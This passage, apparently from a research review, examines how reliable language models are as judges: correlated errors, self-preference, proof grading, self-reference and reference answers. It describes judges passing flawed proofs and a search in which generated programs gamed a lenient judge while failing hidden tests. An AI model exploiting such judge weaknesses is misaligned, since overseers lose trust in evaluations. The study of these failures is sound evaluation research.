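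They then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across more than 350 models, even after accounting for shared developers and similar size. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing.

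### Do more judges help?

Later measurements suggest that adding judges helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

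Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth, if their errors have an average correlation of *r*, is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. However, the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

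Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics questions. All of them failed the same 17 questions (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Strong models solve nearly all of the questions in this test, so some of the 17 shared failures may be due to errors in the answer key or right answers that the automatic grader didn't recognize.

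Choosing a judge from a different model family, as is usually advised, changed little about how often both models accepted the same false claim in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

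These results are consistent with *TCS-BENCH*, where critiques from a different model helped select correct proofs. When two models' errors are only partly correlated, one model can still catch some of the other's, and a written critique of a proof contains more information than a vote on a short claim.

### Justified and harmful self-preference

A judge is more similar to itself than to any other model, and many studies have found that models prefer their own answers, though this isn't necessarily a bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging itself against a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own answer every time.

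Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from harmful preference by using mathematics, knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For pairs with exactly one right answer, the researchers calculated two rates:

legitimate self-preference = times the judge chose its own answer and was right / times it chose its own answer

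harmful self-preference = times the judge chose its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong

Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer on the mathematics test MATH500, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

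Both figures can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs the judge's own answer is right 960 times, and the judge chooses it in 950 of those. In the other 40 pairs its own answer is wrong, and it still chooses that answer 34 times. The judge is then right in 950 of the 984 cases where it prefers its own answer, or 97%, but it corrects only 6 of its 40 errors.

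Harmful self-preference was higher in stronger models, clearly in mathematics and general knowledge but less clearly in programming. This fits the finding that stronger models make more convincing errors, but it doesn't prove that judges favor answers because they wrote them. A judge that finds a mistaken argument convincing might prefer it whoever wrote it. An experimenter could test this by giving the judge another model's answer containing the same mistake. Earlier research on summaries did find that models better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly, so recognition may play some part.

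The 86% figure comes from judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, and models trained to reason at length had the least. Those models can still show it, as their poor judging of their own answers in *TCS-BENCH* demonstrates.

### Grading long proofs

The hardest current test is grading long mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which have no short final answer to check. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one false claim can undermine a proof even if every later step follows correctly from it. A computer can check proofs written in a formal language, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that most mathematics written by models isn't checked this way.

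For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. Experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven models graded the same proofs using a rubric the experts had refined. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The last column below is calculated from the other two and the experts' overall pass rate of 67.7%.

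| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | All proofs passed | Share of passed proofs that were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 74.1% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 72.2% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 90.2% | 27% |

A judge that passed every proof would have 32% in the last column, so Llama 4 Maverick added very little. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts' partly because its errors canceled out. Per 1,000 proofs, it passed about 128 flawed ones and failed about 83 sound ones.

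A "flawed" proof can be anything from nonsense to a nearly complete proof with one serious gap, and the nearly complete ones are probably the hardest to catch. Changing the rubric hardly affected GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts, and the judges were similarly lenient when told simply to pass or fail each proof. Favoritism explains little of this leniency, because the judges treated proofs from their own model family almost the same as other proofs.

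Some judges inflated scores most in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward proofs there for looking rigorous. But several of the models that wrote the proofs did badly in combinatorics, and a judge that is equally lenient in every field will inflate scores most where the most proofs are flawed.

Models did much better at checking proofs of olympiad problems. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, GPT-5.2 accepted only 5% of flawed proofs when set to reason at length, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 14% on a low reasoning setting. Neither had a rubric or a reference proof. The difference from *QEDBENCH* could come from the problems, the prompts, the models that wrote the proofs or the definition of a flaw, so none of these figures is a general error rate for frontier models.

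In the olympiad study, some judges passed flawed proofs by repeating the faulty reasoning and marking it valid. Others noticed a gap, supplied the missing argument themselves and then gave the proof credit for it. A more capable judge might have more opportunities to make the second mistake, since it can repair more gaps.

Agreement between judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three inexpensive models a correct proof and a grading rubric for each olympiad problem. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the candidate proofs that all three models passed.

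Research papers are even harder to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested judges on mathematics papers with errors that their authors later corrected. Even with eight attempts per paper, the judges missed about 40% of the known errors. They also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some of these may have identified real mistakes that the authors never noted.

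Newer models have the same problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof drafted by GPT-6 Pro that contained a major error. An AI reviewer missed the error, but OSVerify, a proof-checking system that can run on frontier models, found it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. OSVerify also found significant mistakes in all eleven papers in an AI-written set from OpenAI, which the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions survived revision. These cases were selected, so they can't show how often frontier models miss errors, but they show that a proof can pass several AI reviews and still be wrong.

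Objections to a proof need checking too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no remaining substantive error in any principal result it examined, but the auditors had to withdraw one of their own criticisms. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The criticism was plausible, but it applied to a formula that wasn't in the original proof.

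## How does self-reference work, and why does it tie judging to generation?

With self-reference, a judge answers the question before it sees the candidate answer, so that a plausible wrong answer is less likely to mislead it. Lin and colleagues found that this makes a model's success as a judge depend much more closely on its success in answering, and they propose self-reference as a way to keep the two abilities from diverging as models develop. Much of this dependence follows from the method itself, though, and it doesn't by itself make a judge more accurate.

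### Answering before reading

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a math problem. Leo starts with 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie. How many does he have left?

1. The judge receives only the question and works out an answer: 10 + 12 − 5 = 17.
2. A program copies this solution into a new prompt as the reference answer, next to the question and the candidate, which is 11.
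3. The judge solves the problem again, compares its result with both answers, explains any difference and gives a verdict. Since 11 is not 17, it should reject the candidate.

The judge is never given the true answer. If it had left out the sister in the first step, its reference would have been 27, and it would probably have rejected a candidate answer of 17.

The idea goes back to Zheng and colleagues. In their small test, GPT-4 judged mathematics answers better when given its own separately written answer as a reference. Telling it to solve the problem first, with the candidate answers already in view, helped less. In many cases, GPT-4 then made exactly the same mistake in its own working that appeared in the answers it was judging.

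Later results also suggest that a judge accepts fewer wrong answers if it solves the problem before seeing the candidate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that had to commit to its own answer and then compare it with the candidate accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, contrasts this with 71.9% for a judge that worked through the problem with the candidate in view. Gozel also checked the standard judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation toolkits. None of the 24 prompts for which a committed answer would make sense required one, and nine used the weaker instruction to solve the problem with the candidate in view.

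### What changed with self-reference

In Lin and colleagues' main results, the partial correlations between answering and judging were mostly weak without self-reference. Adding self-reference raised them by about 0.35 on average, and they then exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset.

The next table gives the average over the 11 judges for each dataset, calculated from the paper's individual results. (The average for GSM-Symbolic P2 leaves out Mistral Medium 3, whose correlation is undefined.)

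| Dataset | Possible answers | Without self-reference | With self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | any number | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GSM-Symbolic P1 (word problems) | any number | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| GSM-Symbolic P2 (word problems) | any number | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| MMLU-Pro | ten options | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot Arena | A, B or tie | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| MT-Bench humanities | A, B or tie | 0.22 | 0.77 |
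| MT-Bench roleplay | A, B or tie | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| MT-Bench writing | A, B or tie | 0.28 | 0.79 |

Judging improved less consistently. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference raised the F1 score only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will differ between datasets. Judging improved most on questions that the judge had answered correctly and the generator had not. Scores on these questions rose from a range of 0.46–0.75 to a range of 0.78–0.97, although it is unclear exactly what the scores measure. Judging got worse on questions that the judge had answered wrongly.

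Lin and colleagues conclude that developers who have no answer key can choose a model as a judge by how well it answers questions, provided they use self-reference. They also conclude that, because self-reference ties the ability to judge to the ability to answer, it reduces the risk that the two will diverge as models develop.

### A judge that only compares answers

A simple model helps test the second conclusion. Suppose the judge takes the method literally and accepts a candidate exactly when it matches the judge's own answer. Lin and colleagues don't derive the consequences of this rule. Each question has one right answer, which the judge gives with probability *g* and the generator with probability *p*. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability *c*. Apart from this, their errors are unrelated.

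| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer is correct | accepts, a right verdict | rejects, a right verdict |
| Judge's own answer is wrong | rejects, a wrong verdict | rejects unless the two errors coincide, so right with probability 1 − *c* |

The judge is therefore right whenever its own answer is right, and also when both answers are wrong in different ways:

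judging accuracy = *g* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)

If the generator is right half the time and *c* is 0.2, a judge that answers 60% of questions correctly will judge 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 76% of answers correctly. A judge that answers 90% of questions correctly will judge 94% of answers correctly. If a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so *c* is 1 and judging accuracy equals *g*.

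The judge accepts a share *g* of correct candidates and a share (1 − *g*) × *c* of wrong ones.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, published a close relative of this model. They start from the idea that a judge with no answer key must in effect solve the question again and see whether the candidate agrees. If there are *m* options and wrong answers fall on them at random, then *c* is 1/(*m* − 1), and

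balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + *g* − (1 − *g*) / (*m* − 1)]

This is above the chance level of 50% only if *g* is greater than 1/*m*, so a judge that picks its own answers at random judges no better than chance. The judge must be more accurate if the models tend to make the same mistakes. On the four-option questions where Kim and colleagues found that two wrong models chose the same option 60% of the time, the judge would have to answer more than 37.5% of questions correctly, instead of more than 25%.

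The model also helps explain the threshold near 50% on MMLU-Pro. With ten options and a generator that is right half the time, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 67%. A judge that only checks whether an answer matches its own exceeds this once it answers about 53% of questions correctly. On balanced accuracy, it would need to answer only more than 10% correctly to beat accepting everything. The real judges didn't accept everything, so the comparison is rough, but the threshold probably depends a good deal on the use of F1, which penalizes judges only lightly for accepting too much.

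### Do real judges behave like this?

Real judges follow a reference, but not mechanically. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the values, such as a rental car's ID, that AI agents enter when they use other software. The judges saw a reference, written by a separate model, that gave the expected value. The researchers then replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

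On two of the three datasets, the four judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often after the change, and wrong ones 20 to 58 points more often. A judge that only compared answers would have changed every verdict. On the third dataset, where the researchers had generated the wrong values by rule, the judges accepted wrong values at most 20 points more often. They evidently still used some judgment of their own, at least when the reference looked odd.

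Chen and colleagues tested whether their formula predicts how well judges perform when nobody tells them to compare answers. They treat the prediction as an upper limit, because shared errors and random noise both push a judge's performance below it. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a correct candidate above a wrong one, which equals balanced accuracy when a judge can only accept or reject.

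| Judge and task | Questions the judge solved | Predicted limit | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, research mathematics | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet, factual questions | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku, factual questions | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet, graduate science | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku, graduate science | 54.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Four of the five results stay within the limit. The exception may come from the test's mix of easy and hard questions. A judge can look good without reading the answers if it gives high marks to every answer on an easy question, because more of those answers are right. Chen and colleagues could correct for this in the first three cases by comparing answers to the same question, but they couldn't in the last two. On Claude Sonnet's factual questions, the correction lowered the measured value from 0.86 to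 0.74. Another possibility is that Haiku solved more of the science questions when it could see another model's working.

Published test scores can also be a poor guide to *g*. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84.0% when Chen and colleagues left out questions on which it ran out of space before answering, and 62.6% when they counted those as failures. Its accuracy was 54.7% on similar questions from a newer test, which it was less likely to have seen in training. Putting 84.0% into the formula gives a limit of 0.89, far above the 0.74 they measured, so someone who chose a judge by its published score would expect too much of it.

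### How much of the correlation comes from the design?

If a judge only compares answers, the same assumptions give the partial correlation that Lin and colleagues measured:

*r* = √*g* × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*] / √{*p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × [1 − (1 − *g*) × *c*]}

With two possible answers, *c* is 1 and the correlation is exactly 1, however good the judge is. At the other extreme, where wrong answers never coincide, the correlation is √*p*. For a generator that is right half the time, that is 0.71, whether the judge can answer 10% of the questions or 90%. The method therefore produces a high correlation when the judge follows instructions, so a high correlation is not evidence that the judge is good.

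This partly explains why the correlations were higher on MT-Bench than on MMLU-Pro. MT-Bench tasks have only three possible answers, so when the generator and the judge are both wrong, they often choose the same answer. Suppose the generator is right half the time and the judge 60% of the time. With three equally likely answers, the predicted correlation is 0.82, and it approaches 1 if models rarely declare a tie. With ten possible answers and random errors, it is 0.72.

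The observed averages were 0.79 for MT-Bench writing and 0.53 for MMLU-Pro. They are in the predicted order but both lower than predicted, as expected if judges sometimes depart from their references. Some of the shortfall on MMLU-Pro may also come from hard questions that neither model can answer. If the judge can answer 80% of the questions that the generator gets right but only 40% of the others, the prediction falls to 0.63 for questions with ten options, though it stays at 1 for questions with two.

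The number of possible answers can't fully explain the correlations. One judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, had correlations of only 0.42 to 0.54 on the three MT-Bench tasks, while the other judges' were mostly above 0.7. It may have relied less on its references. The word problems fit the prediction worst. If 90% of the candidates are correct and wrong numbers seldom coincide, the predicted correlation is about 0.95, but the observed averages were between 0.47 and 0.69. The judges made so few mistakes on these problems that a few stray verdicts would lower the correlation sharply.

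### Tied to generation, but not necessarily better

The model does support Lin and colleagues in one respect. If a question has one right answer, a judge that only compares the given answer with its own gives the right verdict whenever its own answer is right. Its judging accuracy therefore can't fall below its answering accuracy, whether or not its errors resemble the generator's. This rules out evaluation lag, by its simplest definition, within a single language model.

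But the guarantee concerns the judge's own accuracy, and the generator may be much more accurate. Suppose the judge answers 60% of questions correctly, the generator 90%, and *c* is 0.2. Only 63% of the verdicts will be right, whereas accepting every answer would be right 90% of the time. The judge can still be useful as a filter, since 98.5% of the answers it accepts are correct. But it also rejects 40% of the correct answers, including all those that the generator knows and the judge doesn't.

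The 98.5% figure also depends on the two models' errors being unrelated. In the next example, the judge and the generator are each right 90% of the time, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In the second column of figures, they tend to fail on the same questions. The judge correctly answers 95% of the questions the generator gets right, but only 45% of those the generator gets wrong.

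| | Unrelated errors | Errors on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Correct candidates accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong candidates accepted | 6% | 33% |
| Judging accuracy | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted candidates that are wrong | 0.7% | 3.7% |

When the judge and the answering model struggle with the same questions, judging accuracy goes up slightly, but the judge accepts more than five times as many wrong candidates. In the extreme case, a model judges its own answers and always answers a given question the same way. It then accepts every answer, right or wrong, so its judging accuracy equals its answering accuracy and its judgments don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

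Gozel's main experiment shows the same problem with a real judge. A search program repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 5 for solutions to small programming tasks, starting each new batch from the two highest-scoring solutions so far. Half of the score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests, which did not affect the search, measured whether the programs worked.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching ranges of numbers. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged the range from 1 to 2 with the range from 3 to 4. The judge, Opus 4.8, found the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own solution first and compare the programs with it, neither run had any such failures.

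On a second task, reading lengths of time from text, the same precaution increased the number of high-scoring but faulty programs in the two runs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted some badly formed inputs and passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the programs ended up passing exactly the same share as the judge's solution, while their average score was 0.99. In the other, they recovered to 96%, so an optimized generator doesn't always end up with the judge's mistake.

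The success on the first task may have been partly luck. Opus 4.8 solved that task in only one of Gozel's three trials, so another attempt could have given it a faulty reference. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and even with the ordinary prompt, only 4 of 96 programs fooled it. Neither model ever solved the second task. These samples are tiny, but they support choosing a judge by measuring how well it answers the task in question, rather than assuming that the larger model is better.

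### When comparing is worse than checking

Self-reference can also make a good judge worse. Suppose a model can solve only 10% of a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles but can check a completed grid correctly 95% of the time, whether or not it could have solved the puzzle. Half of the grids it receives are correct. If the model instead accepts only grids that match its own attempts, its accuracy falls to about 55%. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, and two wrong grids will almost never be identical, so the model rejects nearly every wrong grid but also rejects the 90% of correct grids whose puzzles it couldn't solve.

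| | Checks the grid | Compares it with its own attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grids accepted | 95% | 10% |
| Wrong grids accepted | 5% | 0% |
| Judging accuracy | 95% | 55% |
| Partial correlation between solving and judging | 0 | 0.71 |

By the measure Lin and colleagues use, the second judge is much better, because its judging now correlates with its ability to solve the puzzles. But it no longer checks the rows and columns, which is what made judging easier than solving, and it rejects nine out of ten correct grids. A real judge might still check them and overrule its reference, but then its judging would depend less on its ability to solve, and the correlation would fall again.

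Chen and colleagues therefore limit their model to questions that have a single answer and no easy way to check it. They note that the model underestimates judges that can test a candidate answer in some other way, for example by checking its units or one step of a proof. On tasks that allow such tests, a weak correlation between answering and judging can be a good sign.

The method also makes mistakes when a question has several correct answers. A question that asks for a prime number between 20 and 40 has four: 23, 29, 31 and 37. A judge that always answers correctly, but picks among the four at random, will match only a quarter of the correct candidates. If half of all candidates are correct, it will reject every wrong one, but only 62.5% of its verdicts will be right. Improving its ability to answer can't fix this. A sensible judge that answered 23 would see that 29 is also prime, but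 it is harder to recognize that two different programs or essays are equally good.

Judges do seem to be misled in this way. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), judges looked for errors in summaries of news articles. Letting them read the article made their objections more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. Judges given only the reference did no better than judges given neither, with a balanced accuracy of 55.2% against 56.5%. The reference summaries came with the dataset, so their quality was not the problem. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. Ma and colleagues likewise note that a reference naming one correct value can lead a judge to reject another correct one.

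A looser form of self-reference doesn't require an answer to match the judge's own. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied judges of AI agents that operate websites, computers and robots, where many different sequences of actions can complete a task, such as adding the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The judge first saw only the task and the starting screen, and described in general terms what a good attempt would involve. It then used this description to assess the agent's actions. This method improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by up to 14. The judge still relies on its own understanding of the task, so it can reject a good approach that its description leaves out, but it can recognize a failure without first completing the task itself.

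## Are a judge's own reference answers good enough?

A judge's own answer is the easiest reference to get, but nobody has checked it. To measure how much this matters, researchers compare how well the judge does with no reference, with its own answer, and with a reference written by a human expert. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on business and finance questions, where experts could say which answers were right.

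### Finance questions with expert answers

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's financial statements. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all 200, which gave 1,200 answers. Three annotators graded each answer and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also graded the answers to them. The researchers excluded the 14% of cases in which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

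Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task they marked a single candidate answer as correct or incorrect, and in the other they picked the correct answer from a pair. The table gives their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa. The averages over the five judges are calculated from the paper's individual results.

| | GPT-4o, no reference | GPT-4o, own answer | GPT-4o, human reference | Average, no reference | Average, own answer | Average, human reference |
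|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, judge could answer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Pairs, judge could not answer | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Single, judge could answer | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Single, judge could not answer | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa on pairs was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. Most of that gap was also there without a reference. Adding its own reference raised kappa by 0.08 on the questions it could answer and lowered it by 0.14 on the ones it couldn't. With a human reference, kappa on the questions it couldn't answer was 0.83. If there were no ties, GPT-4o would be choosing the correct candidate on those questions 65% of the time with no reference, 58% with its own and about 92% with a human's.

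The loss of 0.14 is uncertain because each of the two kappas has a margin of error of 0.08 or 0.09. But three of the other four judges also did worse with their own references on pairs whose questions they couldn't answer, and the fourth stayed the same. One likely reason is that a pair could include the judge's own wrong answer, which would agree with its reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more lenient towards their own wrong answers than towards other models', especially when they had their own reference or none.

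When the judges graded one candidate answer at a time, their own reference answers made hardly any difference on average. On questions they couldn't answer, they had little accuracy to lose, because their verdicts without a reference were already close to chance.

GPT-4o answered about 70% of the 200 questions correctly. If the pairs were spread evenly over the questions, its own references would have raised its kappa by only about 0.01 overall, because the losses nearly cancel the gains. Human references would have raised it by about 0.26.

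### Checking a reference instead of writing one

A model's answer can also be a useful reference if experts have checked it. Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that experts confirmed GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave its answers to all five judges as references. Kappa was 0.61 with these answers, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with a human one. On questions that a judge couldn't answer itself, GPT-4o's checked answers raised kappa from 0.22 to 0.52. Four of the five judges were using another model's answers, so the result is stronger evidence for checked references than for a judge's own answers.

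The researchers also edited the human references to reach a wrong answer while keeping their style. These edited references lowered kappa to 0.21, well below the score with no reference. A reference from an unrelated question lowered kappa much less.

A good reference can matter more than a good judge. Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B with human references can judge better than GPT-4o without them. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had found that models could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, as long as they had a reference.

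Developers don't always check the references they use. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these references were faulty. Some gave the wrong answer, and others reached the right one through invalid reasoning. The benchmark's standard procedure gives the references to the judge, so anyone who followed it with GPT-4 as the judge had it grade answers against references it had written.

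Even a correct reference doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 candidate answers, with the right answers supplied, and the best judge, gpt-oss-120b, was correct on 95.9%. On 1,000 harder cases, which had split five strong judges three to two, the best score was 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on these, hardly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

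### A frontier judge without the answer key

The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment are now old, but a much stronger model can still depend heavily on a reference. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models as judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Many questions ask for a count, a trend or a median over many published devices. The researchers computed the true answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers for the judges to assess, and 20.4% of these were correct.

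The balanced accuracy in the last column is calculated from the two error rates.

| Judge | Answer key? | Wrong candidates accepted | Correct candidates rejected | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 | 56.6% |
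| Qwen3-8B | yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 | 59.8% |

Both small judges did better with the key than Opus 5.5 did without it. Without the key, Opus 5.5 had a false positive rate of 11%, and because most of the candidates were wrong, about 38% of the ones it accepted were errors. Passages from the scientific literature barely helped, since eight passages can't show the median of hundreds of devices.

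Opus 5.5 had the most trouble judging the best of the six systems, which could query the database and was right 52.6% of the time. Without the answer key, Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for systems that only searched text. Some of these errors were hard to see, such as computing a mean instead of a median.

Han and colleagues didn't test having the judge write its own reference answers. That seems unlikely to have helped with most of these questions, because Opus 5.5 didn't have the records it needed to calculate the correct statistics.

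The small judges' generosity without a key seems to be common. In experiments covering three languages, Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges without a reference tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings. On a sample that people had also graded, these changes generally brought the judges into closer agreement with the human graders. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly reports that judges without a reference give most answers scores near the top of the scale, and that those scores vary from one run to the next.

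### When the judge disagrees with its reference

A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. They took factual questions from four datasets, replaced each correct reference answer with a false one, and asked the judges to grade candidate answers against the false one. Some of the false answers were random, such as "Bing Russell" as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and others were plausible mistakes.

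A judge that follows instructions should accept a candidate that repeats the false reference and reject one that gives the true answer. These are the results for four judges on science questions:

| Judge | Random replacement: accepts false answer | Random replacement: accepts true answer | Plausible replacement: accepts false answer | Plausible replacement: accepts true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
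| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B with reasoning | 94.4% | 25.4% | 97.2% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 3.6% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges often disregard the reference in favor of their own knowledge. This fits Qwen 2.5 72B well, which usually accepted the true answer whatever the reference was. But GPT-4o mostly rejected both answers when the replacement reference was random, as if it accepted only answers that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge.

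Judges could follow the instruction to use a reference, but they did so less reliably when it conflicted with their own answer. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the judge applied it about as reliably as it applied the original. Judges also departed from the false reference more often when it named a famous person or the question concerned a fact that never changes. This fits the experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which judges largely followed altered values, such as a rental car's ID, for which they could have had no answer of their own.

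This result counts against using a judge's own answers as references. A judge is least likely to overrule a reference that matches its own beliefs, so when that reference is wrong, the judge will accept candidates that share the mistake and reject those that don't.

With random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell by 49 points. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34 points, but asking it to reason before its verdict increased the loss to 66. Larger judges were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same family. But GPT-5, the newest judge Lee and colleagues tested, lost only 2 points, so their description of a fundamental limitation seems too strong for that model. The larger Qwen 3 model with reasoning lost 14 points and a smaller version lost 40, which suggests that reasoning training alone isn't enough.

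The experiment suggests that giving a judge the correct answer may not fix its mistakes. Suppose a judge mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one, and a user supplies the true answer as a reference. A judge that behaves like Qwen 2.5 72B may still accept the wrong answer. One that behaves like GPT-4o will probably reject it, but may also reject correct answers because they conflict with its initial judgment. One that behaves like GPT-5 will follow the reference even when the reference is wrong, so people will have to check references more carefully as judges get better at following them.

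Real corrections probably work better than this test suggests, because the test's replacement answers were false and a judge had good reason to reject them. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges true answers with worked reasoning, agreement with the experts rose sharply on the questions the judges had got wrong. The judges in Lee and colleagues' test also resisted the replacements least on fast-changing facts, which users most often need to update.

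### Tasks with many acceptable answers

A summary, piece of advice or creative work can differ from the reference and still be good. Whether references help in these cases depends on how the judge uses them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as judges on 1,385 pairs of responses to instructions. Human annotators had already marked the better response in each pair, and the judges had to pick the same one.

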